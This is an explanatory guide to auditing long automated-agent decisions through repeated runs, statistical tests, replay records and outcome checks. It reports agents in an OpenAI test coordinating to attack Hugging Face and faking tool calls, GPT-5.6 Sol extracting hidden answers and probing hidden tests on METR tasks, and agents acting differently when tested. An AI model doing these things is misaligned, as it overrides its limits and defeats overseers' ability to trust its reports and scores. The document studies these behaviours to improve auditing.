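# Auditing long automated decisions by testing outcomes, inputs, assumptions and triggers

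## Why a long decision has to be tested as well as read

An automated agent is a language model running inside a program, called a harness, that can act on the model's requests. The harness gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool, then the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or takes a final action. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean the model and the harness together. This definition is useful to an auditor because a change to either one can change the decision.

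A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from first input to final decision. A step is one action within the run (a model call, a search, a tool call) and its result. The transcript is the stored text of the run, including any written reasoning. The transcript can differ from what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message is that it has booked the flight. Someone has to check the booking database to find out whether the reservation exists.

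People who must rely on an agent's decision will want to know how the agent reached it. Reading the transcript works well enough for a short run but not for a long one, partly because there is too much text and partly because some of what an auditor wants to know is not in the transcript.

### How much there is to read

*SearchAuditor* (2026) studies quite ordinary runs by agents that answer questions by searching. The failed runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 came back from tools and 15,300 were captured reasoning. A token is the unit in which language models read and write, roughly three quarters of a word in English, so the average failed run holds some 49,000 words. An auditor reading 250 words a minute could get through that in a little over three hours, but would spend most of the time on search results.

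The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is at the other extreme. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens, and on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. If each transcript held just one million tokens, a person would need 65,000 hours to read them all once, which is more than thirty years of full-time work.

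The investigators gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 worth of model time that OpenAI supplied free. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The analysis was hard to check because a snippet of a transcript means little without the text around it, and METR concedes that its investigators had to defer substantially to the agents. It also says, plausibly, that the work would have been infeasible in the time available without them. The case was unusual in that it involved hundreds of agents acting together, and the investigators were studying conduct rather than a single decision. It is still the best available measure of how much text agents now produce and how much a serious attempt to read it costs.

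A single business decision can be long enough to raise the same difficulty. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads 3,000 documents (contracts, delivery records, inspection reports, price lists), takes 5,000 steps, writes 4 million tokens and recommends dropping supplier S. Four million tokens are about 3 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take a person 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Reading the 3,000 documents would take additional time.

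A run of the invented agent costs $50. If the reader's time costs $60 an hour, one reading of the transcript costs $12,000, enough to pay for 240 more runs. The company has also made 20 baseline reruns, in which nothing was changed, including the documents and instructions. Of these, 18 (90%) again recommended dropping S and two did not. Such variation is normal in agents, and it affects everything an auditor does afterwards.

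### What a transcript leaves out

Several methods help reduce how much each person has to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) groups the evidence in a transcript into behaviours, so that a monitor can point the user to the decisions most worth checking. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cuts written reasoning into small segments and divides them among human and automated checkers. AI systems can also read whole transcripts, and *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) begins to measure their error rates.

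Even a reader with unlimited time could not be sure from a transcript what the recommendation depended on, because a transcript records only one run. If the recommendation depended on a bad inspection report, the agent would have decided differently in a run where the report was missing or favourable, but the transcript does not include that run. Perhaps the agent discussed the report at length but would have dropped S anyway, on price. Or perhaps it mentioned the report only once, at step 212 of 5,000, and from then on searched only for further complaints. A careful reader can make a good guess about which is true, but to find out, someone has to remove the report and run the agent again.

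The text is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Research with AI Agents* that written reasoning may omit what drove the decision. The record of actions can also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments.

Reading the transcript is still useful. It is how an auditor learns that the agent opened last year's price list by mistake or ignored an instruction, and most ideas about what to test will come from it. If the transcript shows that the agent confused S with another supplier, the company hardly needs an experiment.

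The company cannot validate the agent once and then trust it, as a hospital does with a laboratory analyser. Lotz and Wenzel explain that a laboratory can check its analyser against reference standards without repeating the check at every use, because the task is fixed and the validation data represent it. An agent that receives a different task with every call does not meet this condition. They suggest validating each component separately, for instance an image-analysis model or a database query, but accept that this does not validate which components the agent calls or what inputs it gives them. In the invented case, a good record on past purchasing decisions would give the company some reason to believe the recommendation about S, but the company still would not know whether this recommendation is one of the bad ones.

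### The oracle problem

Software testers met a version of this difficulty decades ago. To test a program, someone gives it an input, observes the output and judges whether the output is right. Testers call whatever does the judging a test oracle. It can be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a person who knows the subject. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the ideal exactly. Let G be the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and let D be an oracle that a tester can actually use. For any record *a* of inputs and responses:

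- D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), so that everything it accepts is correct;
- D is complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*), so that it accepts everything correct.

In general, no usable oracle is both sound and complete, so testers use partial oracles, which give a verdict on only some cases. Where they lack even a partial oracle, a person has to check each output, and the time this takes limits how much they can test.

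In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the worst cases, which she called non-testable programs. Some are written to find an answer that nobody has. In a passage that Barr and colleagues quote, she remarks that there would be no need for such programs "if the correct answer were known". Others produce answers that a tester could check in principle, but checking them would take too much work.

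The recommendation about S has both problems. Checking it by hand takes the 200 hours of reading, plus more time for the documents. Even then, two competent buyers might disagree, and the outcome won't clearly show who was right, because a company that drops S never finds out how the year would have gone if it had kept S.

In response to Weyuker's problem, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers compare the outputs of related runs instead of judging a single output on its own. Take a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. A tester can easily check that the roads on the reported route exist, but in a large network it is hard to check that no shorter route exists. However, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program in both directions. If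 the two lengths differ, the tester knows that the program has a fault without knowing the right length.

In a second example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty program gives a correct answer. The program searches a sorted list for a number by inspecting the middle entry, then continuing in the upper or lower half. The faulty version skips one entry whenever it moves to the upper half. Asked to find 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it inspects 15, moves up, skips 18 and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. A tester who stopped there would pass the program. Chen and colleagues instead use the correct answer to construct the next tests, which search for its two neighbours, 18 and 40. The program finds neither, because it skips 18 on its first move up and 40 on its second.

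Testers call a rule that links such runs a metamorphic relation. For decisions, a plainer name is "consistency rule", meaning a statement of how decisions on related inputs must relate if they are all correct. The rule need not be numerical. Barr and colleagues cite tests of web search engines in which a search for either of two terms must return at least as many pages as a search for one of them. They also describe a statistical form for programs whose output varies from run to run, in which the tester compares sets of outputs without requiring any two to be equal. An agent needs this form because, if the auditor changes something irrelevant in the invented case and the next run keeps S, that may just be the variation already seen in 2 of the 20 baseline reruns.

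The method has limits that matter more for agents than for route-finders. Agreement between related runs does not prove that any of them is right. A program that doubled every distance, for example, would still give the same length in both directions. The rule about two-way roads is a theorem, but a rule about purchasing decisions depends on someone's judgment of what should count. A buyer who thinks reputation is evidence would reject a rule that the supplier's name should make no difference, so a violation of that rule may only show that the rule was wrong.

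### Three questions and five tests

"Is this a good decision?" combines three separate questions: whether the result was good, what the decision depends on, and when it changes. Suppose that S goes bankrupt a month after the company drops it. The result was good, but the agent may have dropped S because it read prices in dollars as prices in euros, in which case the decision depended on an error and the company was lucky. An agent can also weigh the right facts properly and still get a bad result. Even if the company knows what a decision depends on, it may not know when the decision changes. For example, the recommendation may depend on S's prices but stay the same after a 10% price cut and change only at 15%.

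In an outcome test, the auditor scores the decision or its effects using a rule fixed before testing (the outcome measure). In the invented case, the measure might be total purchasing cost over the following year, including the cost of late deliveries.

Three tests check what a decision depends on, each at a different place in the run. In an input shift, the auditor changes the task's inputs, knowing in advance how the decision should respond, and checks whether it does. For instance, if S's delivery record improves and all else stays equal, the agent should not become more inclined to drop S. In an assumption test, the auditor changes one stated premise, such as the forecast of next year's demand, and holds everything else fixed to see whether the recommendation depends on that premise. In step replacement, the auditor takes a recorded run, changes or redraws one step, such as the search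 that turned up the first complaint, and lets the agent continue from there. This shows whether that step affected the outcome.

A trigger test looks for conditions that flip the decision. Some triggers are declared, such as an instruction to drop any supplier whose defect rate exceeds 5%, and the auditor checks whether the decision changes at that limit and only there. Others are undeclared, such as a phrase in a supplier's letter that reverses the recommendation although nobody specified that it should. An undeclared trigger may not appear in the case being audited, so an auditor who varies only the facts the agent saw can miss it.

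Most of these tests require only black-box access, meaning the auditor can choose inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internals. Step replacement also requires the ability to restore the agent to a recorded state, including its files and tool results, and let it continue from there.

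## Stating the claim, making the run repeatable and choosing the number of runs

Rerunning the purchasing agent cannot show whether dropping supplier S is a good idea, because the runs can all agree and still be wrong. Before starting any runs, the auditor needs a claim that the results could refute. The auditor then needs a way to repeat the run with one thing changed, and an estimate of how many repetitions it will take to test the claim.

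### A claim that results can refute

Suppose the transcript in the invented case suggests that the recommendation depends on one bad inspection report from March. The auditor can test this suspicion by starting with the claim that the agent recommends dropping S as often without the March report as with it. To make the claim testable, the auditor chooses an outcome measure and the size of change that matters. The measure is the recommendation itself, which the agent enters in a field that allows only "drop" or "keep", so that a simple program can read it. The change that matters is a fall of 20 percentage points, from 90% to 70%.

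The auditor has to make both choices before seeing any results. An auditor who looks at the results first can pick from many measures (the recommendation, the strength of its wording, the number of complaints it cites), and one of them will probably have moved by chance. The choice of 20 points is a business judgment. The company would want to know if a single report changed the outcome by that much, but it would hardly care about a fall from 90% to 88%. With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically detectable, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

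Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write *f* for the system and *g* for a requirement, and they count the system as compliant if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The test begins from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and the auditor gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong. The presumption can go either way. In the supplier case, let *d* be the fall in the share of "drop" recommendations when the March report is missing:

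- If the auditor presumes that the report makes no difference, the null hypothesis is *d* ≤ 0, and someone has to produce enough evidence to show a fall.
- If the auditor presumes that the report matters, the null hypothesis is *d* ≥ 20 points, and the company has to produce enough evidence that the fall is smaller.

Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. It is easy to overlook but can decide the audit's result. Suppose the company pays for only 20 runs of each kind, and the agent recommends dropping S in 18 runs with the report and 15 without it. The estimated fall is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 38. If the audit presumes that the report makes no difference, the recommendation passes, because chance could explain the fall. If it presumes the opposite, the recommendation fails, because the true fall could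 easily exceed 20 points.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, has the same gap. According to Cen and Alur, it asks for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. A test can produce significant evidence only against a null hypothesis, not for it. If the audit presumes that the tool is fair, an employer has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

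The auditor must also choose a tolerance, which is the acceptable rate of false alarms (commonly 5%), and a model of how the results arise. In the supplier case, the simplest model treats every run as an independent draw from the same agent with the same documents. The error rates below all depend on that model, whose assumptions often don't hold.

Cen and Alur concede that a hypothesis test would not necessarily show whether a system made a mistake in a specific instance. The claim about the March report is about what the agent tends to do with these 3,000 documents, and the original recommendation was one sample of that behavior.

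### Records that make a run repeatable

To test the claim, the auditor needs two sets of runs that differ only in the March report. But by next week the search engine may return different pages, a colleague may have updated the price database, and the provider may have changed the model behind the same product name. The company therefore has to store the documents, the instructions, the harness version, the model version and settings, and every tool request and its result.

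*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) borrows its approach from debugging tools that record a program's execution and play it back. Its software records every input that could vary and re-executes the predictable parts exactly. It treats the model call as the only part that nobody can reproduce on demand, so it stores the model's output and measures how closely a replay matches it.

Some tools act on the world. If the purchasing agent can send email, 20 reruns could send S 20 messages, and the replies would change the later runs. The auditor replaces such a tool with a mocked one that only returns a prepared result. Playing back stored results works only while the agent makes the same requests as the original run, and a rerun may search for something new. A frozen copy of the database can answer new searches, but it can't supply S's reply to an email, so the auditor has to decide in advance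 whether to invent a reply or end the run there. Shah's demonstrations use only mocked tools and don't cover real tools with side effects.

The harness should write the log to storage that the agent cannot change. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents faked tool calls. An auditor can detect a fake call by comparing the transcript with a separate list of the calls the harness ran. The company can also compute a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and leave the hashes with an outside party.

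*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists twelve requirements a file must meet before anyone can establish which step caused an outcome. Mahale derives them by working backwards from the analysis to the records. Most of them appear here in simplified form.

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and whose output each step used | To restore the agent to the point just before a given step |
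| The full input and output of every step | To have something to compare a changed step with |
| The rule that turns the final output into a decision, with its version | To keep variation in the scoring apart from variation in the agent |
| Model version, software versions and type of chip | To tell a change in the agent from a change in the machines |
| The side effects of each tool | To know which tools must not run again |
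| Outside data that a tool read, and when it read them | To give every rerun the same surroundings |
| The random key and the token probabilities behind each model call | To rerun later steps with the same luck as before |
| Who holds which part of the record | To reassemble a run that passed through several companies |

Mahale wants the scoring rule to contain no model call, because a model's variation would affect every estimate. The "drop" or "keep" field meets this condition. The random keys take no extra resources if the designers plan for them, but they can't be added afterwards. The token probabilities take the most resources. A company that rents its model over the internet can store only what the provider returns, so that row of the table is usually incomplete. The list is one author's draft, and nobody has yet tried to meet it on a live system.

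### Why the same input gives different runs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program chooses among them. Models that a provider hosts for many customers often give different outputs for identical input even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token.

The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip groups its additions. The model's probabilities therefore shift very slightly with other people's traffic. The most probable token usually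 stays the same, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift may change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text.

Mahale reports a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. The completions first differed at the 103rd token. When the engineers used software whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were the same. So whoever runs the servers can remove this variation, but a customer can't. The invented agent writes 4 million tokens per run, so two runs will very likely choose different tokens at some near-tie early on.

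Shah notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature setting. Shah also found that a model on a local machine replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed. That doesn't help a company whose decision came from a hosted model, because tests on a different model would describe a different agent. Shah deals with this by reporting an action-match rate, the share of actions that an unchanged replay has in common with the recorded run. Mahale adds the rule that an auditor may not report a difference as an effect if it is smaller than the variation between unchanged replays.

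One run per condition would not be enough, even if runs were exactly repeatable. Removing the March report changes the model's input text, which can change how the model resolves near-ties unrelated to the report's content. One run with the report and one without it could differ for that reason alone.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act already gives some people a right to an explanation, but the duty to keep records that could support one has not yet taken effect. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone who believes such a decision has harmed them can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Mahale observes that neither covers how the system produced its output, and that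 the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system, which may know little about its internals.

The dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the act in July 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply later. These sections contain the duties on technical documentation (Article 11) and logging (Article 12). They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the amendment did not change its date, so it has applied since 2 August 2026.

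Its reach until December 2027 is less certain than the date. The regulation deferred Section 1, which includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before Chapter III applies, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that received a request for an explanation today might rely on either the deferral or the exemption, and would not obviously lose.

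Even when the logging duty starts, it may not produce the records in the table above. Its core requirement, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Mahale finds that the act lists minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, and otherwise ties logging to broad purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale. The contents list of *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft European standard on logging, is similar, with headings for events that help with monitoring after sale and by the user. The act also requires companies to keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for a minimum of only six months, so if a dispute starts in the seventh month, the company may still have a description of the system but no record of the run.

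Annex III does not list choosing a supplier, so the invented company would keep its records for its own benefit. A lender with a similar agent would be wise to start keeping records before the law requires it.

### Chance variation and the number of runs

The 20 baseline reruns gave 18 recommendations to drop S, a rate of 90%. Because 20 runs are few, the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is wide, extending from 70% to 97%. If a company removed the March report, did 20 more runs and got 14 recommendations to drop S, it could not be confident that the rate had changed.

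To choose the number of runs, the auditor fixes the false-alarm rate and the power, which is the chance that the test detects a change of the chosen size if the change is real. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, a power of 80% and a fall from 90% to 70%, the usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs in each condition:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)² ≈ 62

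The 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 to the power, and 0.8 is the average of the two rates. The company needs 62 runs with the report and 62 without it. At $50 each, the 124 runs cost $6,200. The existing 20 reruns can count towards the total if the model and everything else are unchanged. With 20 runs per condition, the power would be roughly one in three.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small changes are expensive to detect.

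| Share of "drop" falls from 90% to | Runs per condition | Cost of both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | $2,000 |
| 70% | 62 | $6,200 |
| 80% | 199 | $19,900 |
| 85% | 686 | $68,600 |

The number of runs needed also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company has to show that the fall is smaller than 20 points, and the report in fact makes no difference, about 36 runs per condition give the company an 80% chance of success at a comparable standard of evidence.

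The auditor should alternate baseline runs with test runs. If the company did all the baseline runs in May and all the test runs in June, a change to the hosted model in between would look like an effect of the report. When the test changes a single step of a recorded run, the matching baseline is a replay from that step with nothing changed, like a placebo in a drug trial.

### What a clean result allows

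Sometimes the auditor is looking for a failure that should never happen, rather than comparing two rates. For example, the agent might drop a supplier because it confused two companies with similar names. Suppose 300 independent runs on varied purchasing tasks show no such failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When every run is clean, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

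A 1% failure rate would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 decisions. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs, costing $1.5 million. A bound of one in a million would require 3 million clean runs, costing $150 million. Analyzing the same 300 results more closely wouldn't help, because an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of completing 300 without a failure. A clean result therefore barely distinguishes it from an agent that never fails. When a single failure would be catastrophic, the acceptable rate is so low that showing an agent meets it by testing outcomes alone would be unrealistically expensive.

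### Runs that share documents or a model

The bound of 1% assumes that the 300 runs are independent, which they may not be if they consist of 10 runs on each of 30 tasks. If the agent fails on a task because a price list has an ambiguous column heading, it will probably fail on most of the 10 runs of that task. In the extreme case, where the 10 runs on each task always agree, the auditor has only 30 independent observations, and the bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

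Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation *r* between runs on the same task. With *m* runs per task, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 10 runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound is roughly 5%. If the claim concerns purchasing decisions in general, it is therefore usually better to spend the same money on more tasks than on repeated runs of a few.

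If the claim concerns only the decision about S, repeating that one task is correct, and the runs can be independent draws given those documents and that model. The result then applies only to that decision, with those documents and that model. For example, a model that reads "Ltd" and "LLC" as the same company will do so in every run, so the auditor can't learn from reruns that a different model would have treated them as separate companies.

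### Many tests at once

An auditor with 3,000 documents will want to test more than the March report. If none of 20 changes has an effect, and the auditor tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a level of 0.25%. The comparison of 90% with 70% then needs 118 runs per condition instead of 62. If all 20 tests share one set of baseline runs, the company pays for 2,478 runs, or $123,900. Sharing the baseline saves money, but an unlucky set of baseline runs biases all 20 comparisons in the same direction.

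Cen and Alur point out that the problem worsens when the number of tests isn't known in advance, or when the results of one test suggest the next. Reusing the same data for each new question also invalidates the usual guarantees. One way to use fewer runs is to explore freely with a small number, pick the one or two claims that matter most, and test those on fresh runs. Mahale does something similar in a plan for an experiment not yet run, naming one comparison as primary and labelling the others exploratory.

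### Stopping early and changing course

If the first 15 runs look decisive, the auditor will want to skip the other 109. But an ordinary significance test isn't valid if the auditor checks the results after each run and stops when they look significant. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking is certain to eventually reject a true null hypothesis. They use tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks.

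The auditor tests a claim by betting against it. For example, the claim might be that the agent still recommends dropping S in at least 90% of runs without the March report. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true rate is 70%. After each run, the auditor multiplies the stake by the probability of the result if the true rate is 70%, divided by its probability if the rate is 90%. A "drop" multiplies the stake by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78, and a "keep" multiplies it by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3.

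If the true rate is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 ≈ 1. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every run and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most α, the auditor sets the threshold at 1/α. Statisticians call such a sequence of stakes an e-process.

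Suppose 4 of the first 9 runs recommend keeping S. The stake is then 3⁴ × 0.78⁵, or about $23, so the auditor can reject the claim after spending $450. If the true rate is 70%, the stake takes a little over 20 runs on average to reach $20. Most of the reduction from 124 runs comes from changing the claim, because this test uses 90% as a fixed standard, whereas the earlier comparison also required estimating the baseline.

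The auditor may also change what to test partway through. If the claim is the broader one that removing any single document leaves the rate at 90% or more, the auditor can remove the March report for six runs, then switch to removing a customer complaint and carry the stake over. Reaching $20 refutes the broader claim, but identifying the document responsible takes a separate test.

Zhou and colleagues apply this to groups of inputs. Their "model's null" is the claim that the system scores at least *q* on average in every group above a minimum size, which they set at 5% of inputs in their experiments. Rejecting it means the system has a weak spot somewhere. Their "auditor's null" is the claim that the auditor's search will settle on a weak spot within a budget of *m* observations. Rejecting this second claim means the system has passed that particular audit.

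An auditor can fail a system after any observation by rejecting the model's null, but cannot pass it until the budget runs out. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the auditor's null can reject it with a probability higher than the test's false-alarm rate. A pass also means little if the search was weak. The two claims become exact opposites as the budget grows only if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a weak spot when there is one.

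Their experiments support this. In the first, they simulated AI systems answering GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and gave some of the systems a weakness in chemistry. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a predictor after every answer and sampled where predicted scores were low, detected the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who knew the weak spot in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had the weakness, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a reader could mistake such a pass for proof of robustness.

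The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being given each item's category. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance needed fewer observations to reject the claim of robustness.

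All the adaptive auditors in these experiments were automatic, so the results don't show how well a person would do by choosing the next test on a hunch. The method also assumes that each score is an independent draw once the input is fixed. An auditor who reruns the same few tasks and treats the results as evidence about all purchasing decisions will overstate that evidence, whether they use an e-process or an ordinary test.

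## Checking the outcome

An auditor can check parts of a result without reading any of the 4 million tokens behind it. These checks usually take the least effort in an audit, and they are a sensible place to start because an auditor doesn't need to study a recommendation further if it breaks the company's rules. The right check depends on the kind of decision.

### Four ways to check a result

Where people agree on what the finished work should look like, the auditor can compare the final state with the required effects. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, works this way. The agent receives a description of a fault in a real software project and the code from before the repair, then writes its own repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen.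 One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the repair, which catches repairs that break something else.

If the purchasing agent in the invented case also carried out its recommendation, the order system should show that S's contract has ended and that every part S supplied has a new source. The records of other suppliers should be unchanged. This would show that the agent dropped S properly, but not that dropping S was wise.

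A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable decision must satisfy. For example, the company might require two sources for any safety-critical part and 90 days' notice before it ends a contract. A program can test these rules in seconds, and one violation is enough to reject the recommendation. Constraints suit schedules, budgets and allocations, where many answers are acceptable and nobody can say which is best. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such a check is complete but far from sound, because it accepts every good decision and many bad ones.

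When a decision depends on a few numbers, someone can recalculate them. Suppose the agent reports that a rival would supply the same 200,000 parts a year for $10 each instead of S's $12, which would save $400,000. A buyer checks the rival's offer and finds that the price is €10. At $1.15 to the euro, that is $11.50, so the saving is only $100,000. The buyer has to start from the original documents, because a recalculation from the agent's own price table would repeat the mistake and seem to confirm the result, even if a different AI model did it.

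In back-testing, the auditor gives the agent past cases as they stood on the day of the decision and compares its answers with what happened. This suits decisions that an organisation makes often and whose results arrive quickly, such as small loans or weekly stock orders. Suppose the company runs the agent once on each of 40 suppliers that it reviewed and kept in earlier years. The agent's advice fits the supplier's later performance in 32 cases, or 80% (95% interval about 65% to 90%). The test costs $2,000. It provides evidence about the agent's general record, which may not carry over to S. It also leaves out every supplier that the company dropped, because nobody knows how those would have performed.

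The auditor can remove later documents from a past case but not anything the model learned from them in training. If a supplier went bankrupt in 2024 and the training data included the news, the agent may "predict" the bankruptcy in a review dated 2023.

### When the check is wrong

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tests from the original benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or task description for at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82.

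In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working repairs because of implementation details. For instance, the tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

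The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3 often failed them, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is 82 in 500, or 16.4%. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would then score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of the remaining gap to 100%. The audit could also have missed tests that accept wrong repairs, because OpenAI did not check the problems that o3 reliably passed.

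OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which is another reason to distrust the passes. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement. The safest cases for a back-test are therefore private or more recent than the model's training data.

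An auditor can look for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by having a person judge a sample of the results the check accepted and a sample of those it rejected. Reviewing only the rejections, as OpenAI did, will make a check look too strict.

### When the agent satisfies the check by cheating

An agent can also pass a sound check without doing the work. METR (2026) had to decide how to score such passes when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also put exploits in intermediate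 submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

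METR does not consider any of these three figures a robust measurement. As a measure of what the model can do, counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. All three figures also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because a missed cheat counts as a success under every rule. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

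The auditor should choose the rule for scoring cheats based on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a company can rely on the agent's decisions, a cheat is a failure, whether or not the agent could have succeeded honestly. If the claim is that the agent is too weak to do something dangerous, counting cheats as failures could make it look safer than it is. The auditor should set the rule before the runs and report how the result would change under the other rules.

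If the company scores the purchasing agent on projected cost, the agent can improve its score without breaking into anything, by leaving out the cost of late deliveries. A second measure that the agent doesn't know about would help reveal this, although some agents behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Good results by luck

Even an accurately measured outcome may be weak evidence of how good the decision was, because the outcome also depends on luck. People find it hard to allow for luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to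 go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

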